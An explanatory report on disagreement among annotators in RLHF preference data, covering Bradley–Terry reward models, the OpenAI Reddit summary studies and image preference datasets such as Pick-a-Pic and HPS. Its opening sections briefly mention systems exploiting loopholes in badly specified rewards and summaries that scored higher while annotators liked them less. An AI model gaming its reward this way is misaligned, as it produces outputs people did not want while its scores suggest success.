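# Annotator disagreement in human preference data, and whether one reward model can serve everyone

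## What are preference data and reward models?

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of an AI system, such as two summaries of the same article or two images made from the same caption. A reward model is a separate model that learns from those choices to give any output a numerical score. Developers then use the scores to train the original system to produce outputs that people like. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have applied it to chat assistants, image generators, game-playing programs and robots.

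People who see the same two outputs often choose differently, but the usual reward model gives each output one score for everyone. The way choices are turned into numbers determines what happens to these disagreements. In this report, "annotator" means anyone who makes these choices, whether a hired worker, a researcher or an ordinary user.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so somebody has to define the reward. This is hard outside simple settings. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic. They also warn that a system can exploit loopholes in a badly specified reward formula to earn a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. A formula for a good summary or an attractive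 picture would be no easier to write.

People could instead demonstrate what they want, but many can recognise a good result without being able to produce one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that relies on this ability. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The team asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

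The same reasoning applies to text. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. In *Lecture 8* of a related course, Lambert adds that developers use preferences when a task has no right answer. A program can check a sum or run a software test, but it can't check which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. So developers rely most on preference data where reasonable people are most likely to disagree.

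*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used comparisons to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

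### What a preference pair records

A preference pair has at least three entries: a prompt, the output the annotator chose, and the output the annotator rejected. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that output to the other one. Lambert notes that both answers to a factual question may be wrong, and the pair can still be useful for training if one is less wrong.

Annotators often supply more than a simple choice between two answers, and developers discard some of that information. In Anthropic's early work, annotators used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice before training. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which they recorded as half a vote for each clip, and dropped any pair that the annotator could not compare. Image generators such as Midjourney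 show several pictures for each request and treat the user's selection as the preference.

Annotators can produce many preference pairs by ranking several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked each contractor to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. These pairs are far from independent, since one person produced them all in one sitting. When the team shuffled such pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. They therefore had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

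The three entries don't record who made the choice. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) adds a fourth entry for the annotator, which may be just an ID number or may include demographic details and past writing. The public version of the summary data includes annotator ID numbers, but standard training doesn't use them.

A second gap, harder to repair afterwards, is that most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor, because paying several people to judge the same pair costs more. With one judgement per pair, nobody can tell whether another annotator would have agreed. Agreement can't be taken for granted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements made under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry. An annotator may favour an answer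 because it is longer, or favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually build a reward model for text from a language model that already handles the task. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a prompt and one response as input, and the number is the response's score, usually written r.

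Nobody tells the model what the scores ought to be. The training data contain only choices, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two outputs A and B with scores r_A and r_B, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

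The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap r_A − r_B, often written σ(r_A − r_B). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training then searches for scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

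loss = −average of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice, averaged over all pairs. When the two scores in a pair are equal, the loss for that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the annotator's choice scores 2 points higher than the alternative and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the loss penalizes confident errors heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences between scores.

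Suppose that 100 people compare summary A with summary B, and 70 choose A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. Each vote for A pushes d upwards, with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to B, which is 1 − σ(d). Each vote for B pushes d downwards with force σ(d). The two sides balance when

70 × (1 − σ(d)) = 30 × σ(d)

which happens when σ(d) = 0.7. The fitted gap is therefore d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The average loss at that point is 0.61, not much better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, and no other pair of scores can lower it. In practice a reward model rarely sees the same pair a hundred times. It has to estimate the gap from other pairs that resemble this one.

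Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. If A scores 5.85 and B scores 5, the predictions are the same as if they scored 0.85 and 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general rule that adding to the scores any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and a single score does not measure how good an output is. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

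### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. The system produces N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, by adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the system drifted away from its starting point:

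total reward = r(prompt, output) − β × log(probability under the new system / probability under the old one)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, their model of 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments. When the team trained the system harder to raise the score, the predicted preference kept rising while real annotators liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

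Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same penalised objective, for which the best possible system has a known form: its probability for an output equals the old system's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Turned around, this gives the score in terms of the two systems:

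r = β × log(probability under the new system / probability under the old one) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can substitute the remaining difference into the loss given earlier and train the language model directly on preference pairs. DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the Bradley–Terry model and all its assumptions.

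The standard way to train a reward model is still to maximise the Bradley–Terry likelihood, according to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026). Early reward models covered a single task, such as judging summaries, while many newer ones aim to score almost any kind of output. AI models now supply many of the judgements behind the latest systems, and Lambert reports that the exact balance between human and AI judgements is not public. As of 2026, no openly available model had come with both its human preference data and a full account of how its makers collected that data.

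### The assumption that everyone prefers alike

Statisticians have shown that this kind of fitting recovers the true scores when the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews these results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number captures them, only the gap between scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator made which choice. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

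The last item on that list is the one that matters here. Li and colleagues call it preference uniformity and write it as an equation:

P(A over B, given the prompt and the person) = P(A over B, given the prompt)

for every person. Knowing who is choosing would, on this assumption, tell you nothing more about the choice.

The 70 votes for summary A could come from 100 people who would each pick A seven times out of ten, or from 70 people who always want the short summary and 30 who always want the detailed one. The counts are identical, so the fitted gap is 0.85 in both cases. Under uniformity, only the first case is possible, and a vote for B is a chance departure from a taste that everybody shares. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), which covers both language and image models, describes the standard methods as assuming one universal preference and modelling disagreement as noise.

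Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. That is sensible for mistakes, but a person who consistently prefers the less popular clip looks the same in the pooled data as a person who pressed the wrong button.

Collecting more pairwise choices may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Records of which annotator made each choice may also help. Per-person reward models, which take the user as an extra input, depend on these records.

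The assumption does more harm in some tasks than in others. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable when developers want to capture preferences that most people share, such as for factual accuracy and safety, but doubtful for matters like writing style. The harm grows when the score is used to choose responses, because best-of-N sampling turns a 70–30 preference for A into choosing A over B every time, including for the 30 people who chose B. Ouyang and colleagues saw this problem in their own data and wrote that collecting several judgements per example could show where contractors disagree and where "a single model is unlikely to align to all of them".

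Whether one score per output is enough depends on the reasons for the 30 votes for B. If they were slips or passing moods, a second score would add nothing. But if the same people would choose B again next week, and their choices on other pairs could have predicted it, a single score loses information that a better model could use.

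## How were summary preferences collected, and how often did annotators agree?

Two OpenAI studies of Reddit summaries, from 2019 and 2020, document unusually well how annotators worked and how often they agreed. Six researchers worked on both studies, and they designed the second largely around what had gone wrong in the first. The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary of their own. (The name stands for "too long; didn't read".)

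### The 2019 study: four summaries at a time

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned the language model GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using up to 60,000 human judgements for each task. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI read a post and picked the best of four summaries, so two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. Showing four summaries instead of two gave more information about preferences each time an annotator read a post.

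The team first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because careful annotators used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as the model's summaries changed. Many scores also clustered around 7 and 8, so an annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

Under the written instructions, which were only a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information not in the post. The researchers added about 100 examples they had judged themselves. Scale then had a few trusted annotators answer many questions and mixed the ones they agreed on into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. Freelancers who did badly on these tests lost the job.

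Five different annotators answered 5% of the questions, which made it possible to measure agreement. The researchers sampled 100 of these questions afterwards and had two of the paper's authors answer each one. On Reddit posts, an annotator and an author picked the same summary 38 ± 5% of the time, two annotators 46 ± 2%, and two authors 61 ± 5%. (Ziegler and colleagues also give 46% for authors and annotators in their main text, but their detailed table shows that this figure belongs to pairs of annotators.)

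Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the researchers. Given these margins, the difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the annotators shared a standard that the researchers did not. There is some evidence of that standard in the tuned models.

### A preference for copied text

The model trained on 60,000 judgements copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Annotators still preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts. They also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

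Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are rarely false. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. On this account, the annotators followed their instructions.

The other explanation is that annotators relied on a quick check of whether the summary repeated the post. People who take the same shortcut will also agree with each other, so agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they judged what the researchers cared about.

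Scale collected judgements while the model was training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during that process. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect judgements in large batches and train between batches.

Better supervision would not have removed all the disagreement, since the authors agreed with each other only 61% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to the question, because each of the four summaries usually has some flaw and the annotator has to decide which flaw matters most. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who rank the flaws differently may still accept that both are real.

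### The 2020 study: training annotators to match the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues switched to pairs of summaries and supervised annotators much more closely. Their stated goal was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. An annotator's job was to predict which summary the researchers would choose, so the agreement rates partly measure how well the annotators were trained.

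The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early hires, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They included no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers told annotators that they would learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

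The team recruited annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid annotators by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one incentive to take shortcuts.

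Before seeing the post, annotators read the two summaries in each comparison and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This step was meant to expose ambiguous summaries, which can look clear to somebody who already knows the story. In one record that Stiennon and colleagues published, the post is about a car crash in the Netherlands. The annotator wrote "Unclear what happened" about the human-written summary but still preferred it to the model's, with a confidence of 8.

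That 8 comes from a nine-point scale on which annotators gave both their choice and their confidence in it, from 1 (certain that one summary was better) to 9 (certain that the other was). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt the study with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, read 1 as very low confidence and were surprised that their reward models did well on pairs marked 1. Their results fit the reading that 1 and 9 are both confident answers. The largest reward model predicted the annotator's choice for 80% of pairs marked 1 and 77% of those marked 9, but only 59% and 58% of those marked 4 and 6, where annotators were less sure.

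Most comparisons went to a single annotator. To check quality, the researchers drew 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons from a shared pool and showed annotators where they had disagreed with others. The researchers also occasionally judged comparisons themselves. They ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls about disputed comparisons, and fired the annotators who performed worst. This screening may also have removed people whose tastes differed from the researchers'.

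### How often people agreed

The table shows the main figures from both studies. The 2020 figures exclude comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

| Study | Who is compared | Chance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Annotator with researcher | 25% | 38 ± 5% |
| | Annotator with annotator | 25% | 46 ± 2% |
| | Researcher with researcher | 25% | 61 ± 5% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator with researcher, summaries from one small model | 50% | 77 ± 2% |
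| | Researcher with researcher, summaries from the same model | 50% | 73 ± 4% |
| | Annotator with researcher, all training data (estimate) | 50% | 73 ± 3% |
| | Annotator with annotator, training data | 50% | 72% |
| | Researcher with researcher, after discussion | 50% | about 95% |

The raw percentages are not comparable across the studies because the chance levels differ. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100, annotators' agreement with researchers rose from 17 in 2019 to 54 in 2020, while agreement between researchers changed little, from 48 to 46. The studies also used different summaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training brought annotators up to the researchers' level of agreement and that researchers still disagreed with each other about as much as before.

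The 95% figure may mean that most disagreements are mistakes, which people correct once somebody points them out, or it may partly reflect pressure to conform. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) advise caution in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, citing psychological research in which people in groups moved towards a common answer because they wanted to conform, without the answer improving. Stiennon and colleagues did not test which of these happened. They could have done so by asking the same researchers to judge the pairs again later, alone.

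Agreement also depended heavily on what people were comparing. Researchers agreed with the most proficient annotators about 85% of the time when the choice was between a human-written summary and a fairly random sample from a model. They agreed with the least proficient annotators about 65% of the time when the choice was between two such samples from a single model tuned by reinforcement learning. Two annotators agreed on 71% of pairs from a large model trained to imitate human summaries, and on 60% (plus or minus 6 points) of pairs from the same model after tuning on human preferences. If the drop is real, annotators will disagree more as models improve, because differences between two good summaries are harder to rank.

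Annotators split 4 to 3 on a pair of summaries about a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. Summary A mentioned both the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly said she had doubts about trying dresses on. Summary B was accurate but covered only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The researchers picked this example from ten close votes because one summary was more accurate and the other covered more.

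### More labels or better labels?

Combining several annotators' answers brought the labels closer to the researchers' own. In the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, to cover more pairs.

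Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model did better when they kept the choices annotators had made with low confidence, although it learned less from them than from confident choices. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the others did not improve the model. Even the weakest annotators agreed with the researchers well above chance, so their answers still carried information. These results do not show whether that information reflected a common standard or the annotators' own tastes, because the team measured success by how well a single pooled model predicted choices.

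### Who the annotators were

Twenty-one annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 62% were women, 45% were American, and 30% were Filipino. Two thirds were under 40, nobody was 60 or older, and about 85% had a university degree.

Hagendorff and Fabi argue that such a group will favour information that matters to young people, so the final summaries may leave out what older readers want to know. They did not test this. They also object to the researchers' view that their own judgement can serve as the standard for summaries, and that groups affected by a system need a say only in more contested tasks. Stiennon and colleagues called it "fairly straightforward" to decide what makes a good summary, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers agreeing with each other 73% of the time.

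A few annotators made many of the comparisons. Li and colleagues later used annotator IDs to train per-person models on a subset of these data, the comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation. In that subset, the 40 busiest annotators supplied 38,065 training comparisons, and the top ten supplied 23,299 of those, or 61%. That averages about 2,300 for each of the top ten and 490 for each of the other thirty. A pooled reward model weights every comparison equally, so each of the top ten has, on average, almost five times the influence of each of the other thirty.

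The same ten people made only 30% of the 16,294 comparisons set aside for testing. A reward model's test score on these data therefore depends partly on how well it carries over from one group of annotators to another.

### What the released data contain

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on 64,832 comparisons. By their breakdown, about 44% compared a human-written summary with a model's, and another 41% compared two summaries from the same model, which is among the hardest kinds of comparison to judge. The team had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. The subject matter is also narrow, with around two thirds of the posts about relationships.

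The public release contains more than 64,832 comparisons. Huang and colleagues count 92,858 in its training portion, including a later batch that the original team did not list as training data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) re-analyzes the whole release, including another 84,625 comparisons from the validation portion. It traces the summaries to 81 sources, counting human writers and different versions and settings of the models.

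The validation portion compares summaries from 241 different combinations of sources, while the training portion has only 47. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest reward model predicted 77% of choices in one validation batch but 51%, about chance, in another. They could not explain the difference because the original team documented little about the batches. A single accuracy figure for this dataset means little without knowing which comparisons it covers.

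Most pairs in the release have only one judgement, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of the Reddit comparisons when it calculated what share of annotators preferred each summary.

### Summary preferences since 2020

Later teams have usually collected far fewer comparisons and asked several people about each. For *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned 25 cents a judgement, and three of them judged each pair, for 1,620 judgements in all. *MA-RLHF* (2024) also used three annotators and reports 64% agreement on Reddit summaries, which is lower than the 2020 figure but based on only 50 samples.

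*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a larger collection of preferences, covering long research reports written by AI systems, a task close to summarisation. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate for Reddit summaries six years earlier, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance was higher for law and regulation (0.50, where 1 is perfect) than for the arts (0.35). The reports were much longer and more technical than the Reddit summaries, so the similar rates may be a coincidence, but they show that experts can disagree as often as the Reddit annotators did.

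Experts can also disagree about short summaries. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), experts chose between two summaries of the same résumé that differed in one feature, such as whether they included numbers. Different experts favoured opposite versions. The study is small, with 200 pairs, but its design is useful because carelessness would not easily explain a consistent preference for one version.

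Some researchers now ask annotators for more than an overall choice. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated one human-written summary and five from recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four qualities. The human-written summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while those from GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. Two annotators could agree on all these ratings and still choose different summaries if one cares more about content and the other about fluency.

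The largest change of approach is to have people judge summaries by their own needs. OpenAI's annotators compared summaries of strangers' posts using the researchers' criteria. In *Information Satisfaction* (2026), annotators asked their own questions about scientific literature, and a model immediately wrote four summaries, some of them adapted to what the annotator had said about their background. The annotator then chose between them in a knockout tournament, which takes three comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair, and could answer "neither" if both summaries failed to help. This design can't measure agreement between annotators, because nobody else has the same need.

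PENS, an older dataset of news headlines, records both what each participant likes to read and examples of what they would write. According to *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025), each participant picked at least 50 headlines they liked from 1,000, then wrote headlines for 200 articles without seeing the originals.

Other teams have used language models instead of people to compare summaries. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to choose between summaries and assumed that its choices were highly reliable. One model's choices are cheap to collect, but they don't show how much people differ.

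The 2020 comparisons remain in use because they are numerous and include annotator IDs. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, annotators differ only in a personal multiplier applied to the quality gap between two summaries, so some follow the gap closely and others choose almost at random. Because the multiplier is always positive, an annotator in this model can be more or less consistent than the rest but cannot prefer the summaries that everyone else likes less.

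## How were image preferences collected, and how often did people agree?

Researchers have collected preferences about AI-generated images either by recording the choices people make while creating pictures for themselves or by hiring annotators to compare pictures made from somebody else's prompt. People creating their own pictures know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt, while hired annotators have only the prompt and their instructions.

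### Pick-a-Pic: people judging their own pictures

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that turns text into images. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and selects one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. The preferred image stays on the screen, so consecutive pairs often share an image, and the same person judges all of them.

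In a pilot, the team also tried showing users either four images or two, both without a tie option. Users engaged more and agreed with each other more when they saw two images and could declare a tie. The team did not publish the agreement rates from this pilot.

The team recruited unpaid users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. It banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once, or answered unreasonably fast, and removed their choices from the data. It limited each user to 1,000 interactions but raised that limit from time to time. None of these checks compared a user's choices with anyone else's, so people with unusual taste could remain in the data.

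By the time of the paper, the app had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and 66,798 prompts, or about 150 per user and 15 per prompt. The experiments used an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The public data identify each user by an anonymous number, so researchers can group the choices by person. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists this number alongside the prompt, the IDs of both images and a time stamp.

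### How well could other people predict users' choices?

Kirstain and colleagues used the data to train a pooled reward model called PickScore, starting from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They counted a tie as half a vote for each image. They gave each example less weight the more examples shared its prompt, so someone who made a hundred choices for one prompt counted about as much as someone who made a single choice.

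The team tested PickScore on 500 choices, each from a different prompt. The researchers' friends and colleagues, whom the paper calls experts, tried to predict the same choices. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. PickScore scored 70.5%, the experts 68.0% and a random baseline 56.8%.

The scoring rule probably explains why the baseline is above 50%. Someone who called every pair a tie would earn a full point for each real tie and half a point for every other pair. That strategy would score exactly 56.8% if 68 of the 500 users' answers were ties.

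Kirstain and colleagues describe PickScore's performance as superhuman, but its lead over the experts amounts to 12 or 13 pairs out of 500 and could be due to chance. The experts' low score matters more here. They covered only about a quarter of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, while OpenAI's annotators covered about half of it when they tried to match the researchers' choices of Reddit summaries. (The comparison is rough, because the Reddit figures leave out ties.)

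Kirstain and colleagues point out that the experts did not know the context, idea or motivation behind the prompt. Two people who type "portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear" may be imagining different bears. The experts may also have had different tastes from the users, and the users may have chosen carelessly or changed their minds. The team did not ask users to judge their own pairs a second time, so we can't tell from the 68% figure how much each of these contributed to the disagreement.

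### ImageReward: hired annotators with written rules

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts, with four to nine images for each. They hired annotators through a professional labelling company. After two months, they had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs of images.

Applicants studied the instructions and examples, then took a test that compared their answers with those of the researchers and other annotators. Xu and colleagues did not hire people whose agreement was low. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to someone else to redo.

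For each prompt, annotators rated every image from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and marked faults such as distorted bodies. They then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

The instructions define fidelity partly by example. Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils. An extra leg is plainly a mistake, but a user might have wanted somebody eating noodles by hand. Under the instructions, fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt, except when one image matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse in other ways.

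Even with these rules, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, the same rate as an annotator and a researcher. Two researchers agreed on 71.2%. The margins on these figures are wide, from 5.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Despite the hiring test and the inspectors, agreement was a little lower than the 72–77% for Reddit summaries.

Researchers agreed more often with the annotators' majority choice (73.4%) than with a single annotator, as they did for Reddit summaries. However, Xu and colleagues report that individual annotators agreed with the majority only 53.9% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 65.3% agreement between annotators, since a majority should be easier to match than one person.

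The resulting reward model predicted 65.1% of the choices in its test set. Xu and colleagues built that set from the choices of annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the figure does not show how well the model would predict the other annotators' choices.

### From HPS v1 to HPS v3

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of three reward models, each with its own dataset, called HPD. For the first version, according to Kirstain and colleagues, its makers scraped about 25,000 ratings from a Discord channel run by Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each rating was a real user's choice among several images generated from the same prompt.

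*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) compares HPD v1 with other datasets, including the paper's own PAMELA, in which 15 people rate each image. According to the paper, HPD v1 includes 2,659 users but has no labels showing which user made each choice. Per-person reward models need those labels.

For the second version, annotators made 798,000 choices. Sources differ on how many people judged each image. Maerten and colleagues list 57 annotators and about two ratings per image, while *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten people per image. Dividing the choices by the roughly 433,000 images also gives about two, so Maerten and colleagues may have counted how often an image appears rather than how many people judged it.

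The third version has the most elaborate screening. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs of images. To join the project, an annotator had to match the recorded answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set. Someone guessing would pass less than 1% of the time.

The artists themselves reached what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate. If this means a typical artist matched the recorded answer 80% of the time, that artist would fail the test on about 37% of attempts. Like OpenAI's screening of summary annotators, the test can exclude people with different taste as well as careless ones.

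Other expert panels have disagreed too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five experts compared 612 pairs of images. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers inferred each expert's choices from separate ratings of the two images, kappa fell to 0.306.

Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair in HPD v3. Ma and colleagues asked them to choose the image they preferred after weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, not only how well the image matched the text. They set no fixed standard for a correct answer because they regarded preference as subjective. They then trained HPS v3 only on those new pairs for which the annotators' "confidence" was at least 95%.

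### What the 95% rule removes

Ma and colleagues do not give a formula for confidence, but two published examples show that it is not just the share of votes. A pair on which eight of nine people (89%) agreed received a confidence of 0.98, while one on which 18 of 19 (94.7%) agreed received 0.95. The paper also mentions a 90% threshold for agreement between annotators. Under any of these readings, a pair was kept only if a large majority of annotators agreed.

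Suppose that 70% of all possible annotators prefer image A to image B. If nine of them judge the pair, the chance that at least eight choose the same image is about 20%. If 19 judge it, the chance that at least 18 agree is only 1%. For a pair on which 95% of people prefer A, the corresponding chances are 93% and 75%. The rule therefore removes most of the pairs on which a large minority disagrees. When such a pair is kept, its votes make it look almost unanimous.

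The rule seems to have removed many pairs. Ma and colleagues report average convergence of 76.5% for HPD v3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. Convergence is probably the chance that two annotators agree. It can't be the average share of votes for the winning image, because ten people tossing coins would average 62%, which is higher than the HPD v2 figure. If eight of nine annotators choose the same image, two of them picked at random agree 78% of the time, and larger majorities give higher rates. If convergence does measure this chance, an average of 76.5% must include pairs that failed the test.

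This filter applied to less than half of the final training data. Of the 1.52 million pairs, 652,000 were new pairs that passed it. The team used a model trained on hand-picked examples to select another 250,000 from HPD v2. It also added 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 choices by Midjourney users. These last three sources usually have only one answer per pair, so pairs that people would disagree on can enter the data unmarked.

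### Models learn the choices they are trained on

Ma and colleagues trained the same type of reward model separately on several datasets. The model trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set and 61.0% in ImageReward's. The model trained on ImageReward predicted 64.4% in Pick-a-Pic's test set and 65.5% in ImageReward's. Differences in taste between app users and hired annotators could produce this pattern, as could ImageReward's rules. But the datasets also contain different prompts and images, so the experiment doesn't show how much the collection method matters.

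The question annotators answer can also affect how often a reward model matches their choices. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, asked 15 trained annotators which of two images more closely followed a long prompt, averaging more than 250 words. PickScore matched 49.4% of the 12,832 choices that were not ties, and the ImageReward model matched 50.8%, both about the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models losing information when they compress a long text. But the annotators also judged only how well the image followed the prompt, while the reward models had learned from choices about overall appeal.

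### The 701 disagreements in Pick-a-Pic

Chen and colleagues, who developed the per-person reward model PAL, searched Pick-a-Pic for image pairs that more than one user had judged. Users disagreed on 701 of the 12,487 such pairs in the training set, an agreement rate of 94.4%. They agreed on all 1,261 such pairs in the validation set and all 1,453 in the test set.

These rates are surprisingly high given that experts scored only 68% at predicting users' choices. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of diversity to a rubric that told people to consider aesthetics and the match with the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues describe only a request to select the preferred image.

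The two papers also don't explain how two users came to judge the same pair, given that the app generates images for whoever typed the prompt. The app may have stored some images and shown them to another user with the same prompt. One person may have logged in with both a Gmail and a Discord account, and so received two user IDs. Or the database may have saved one choice twice under different IDs. The 94.4% measures agreement between different people only if the app reused images.

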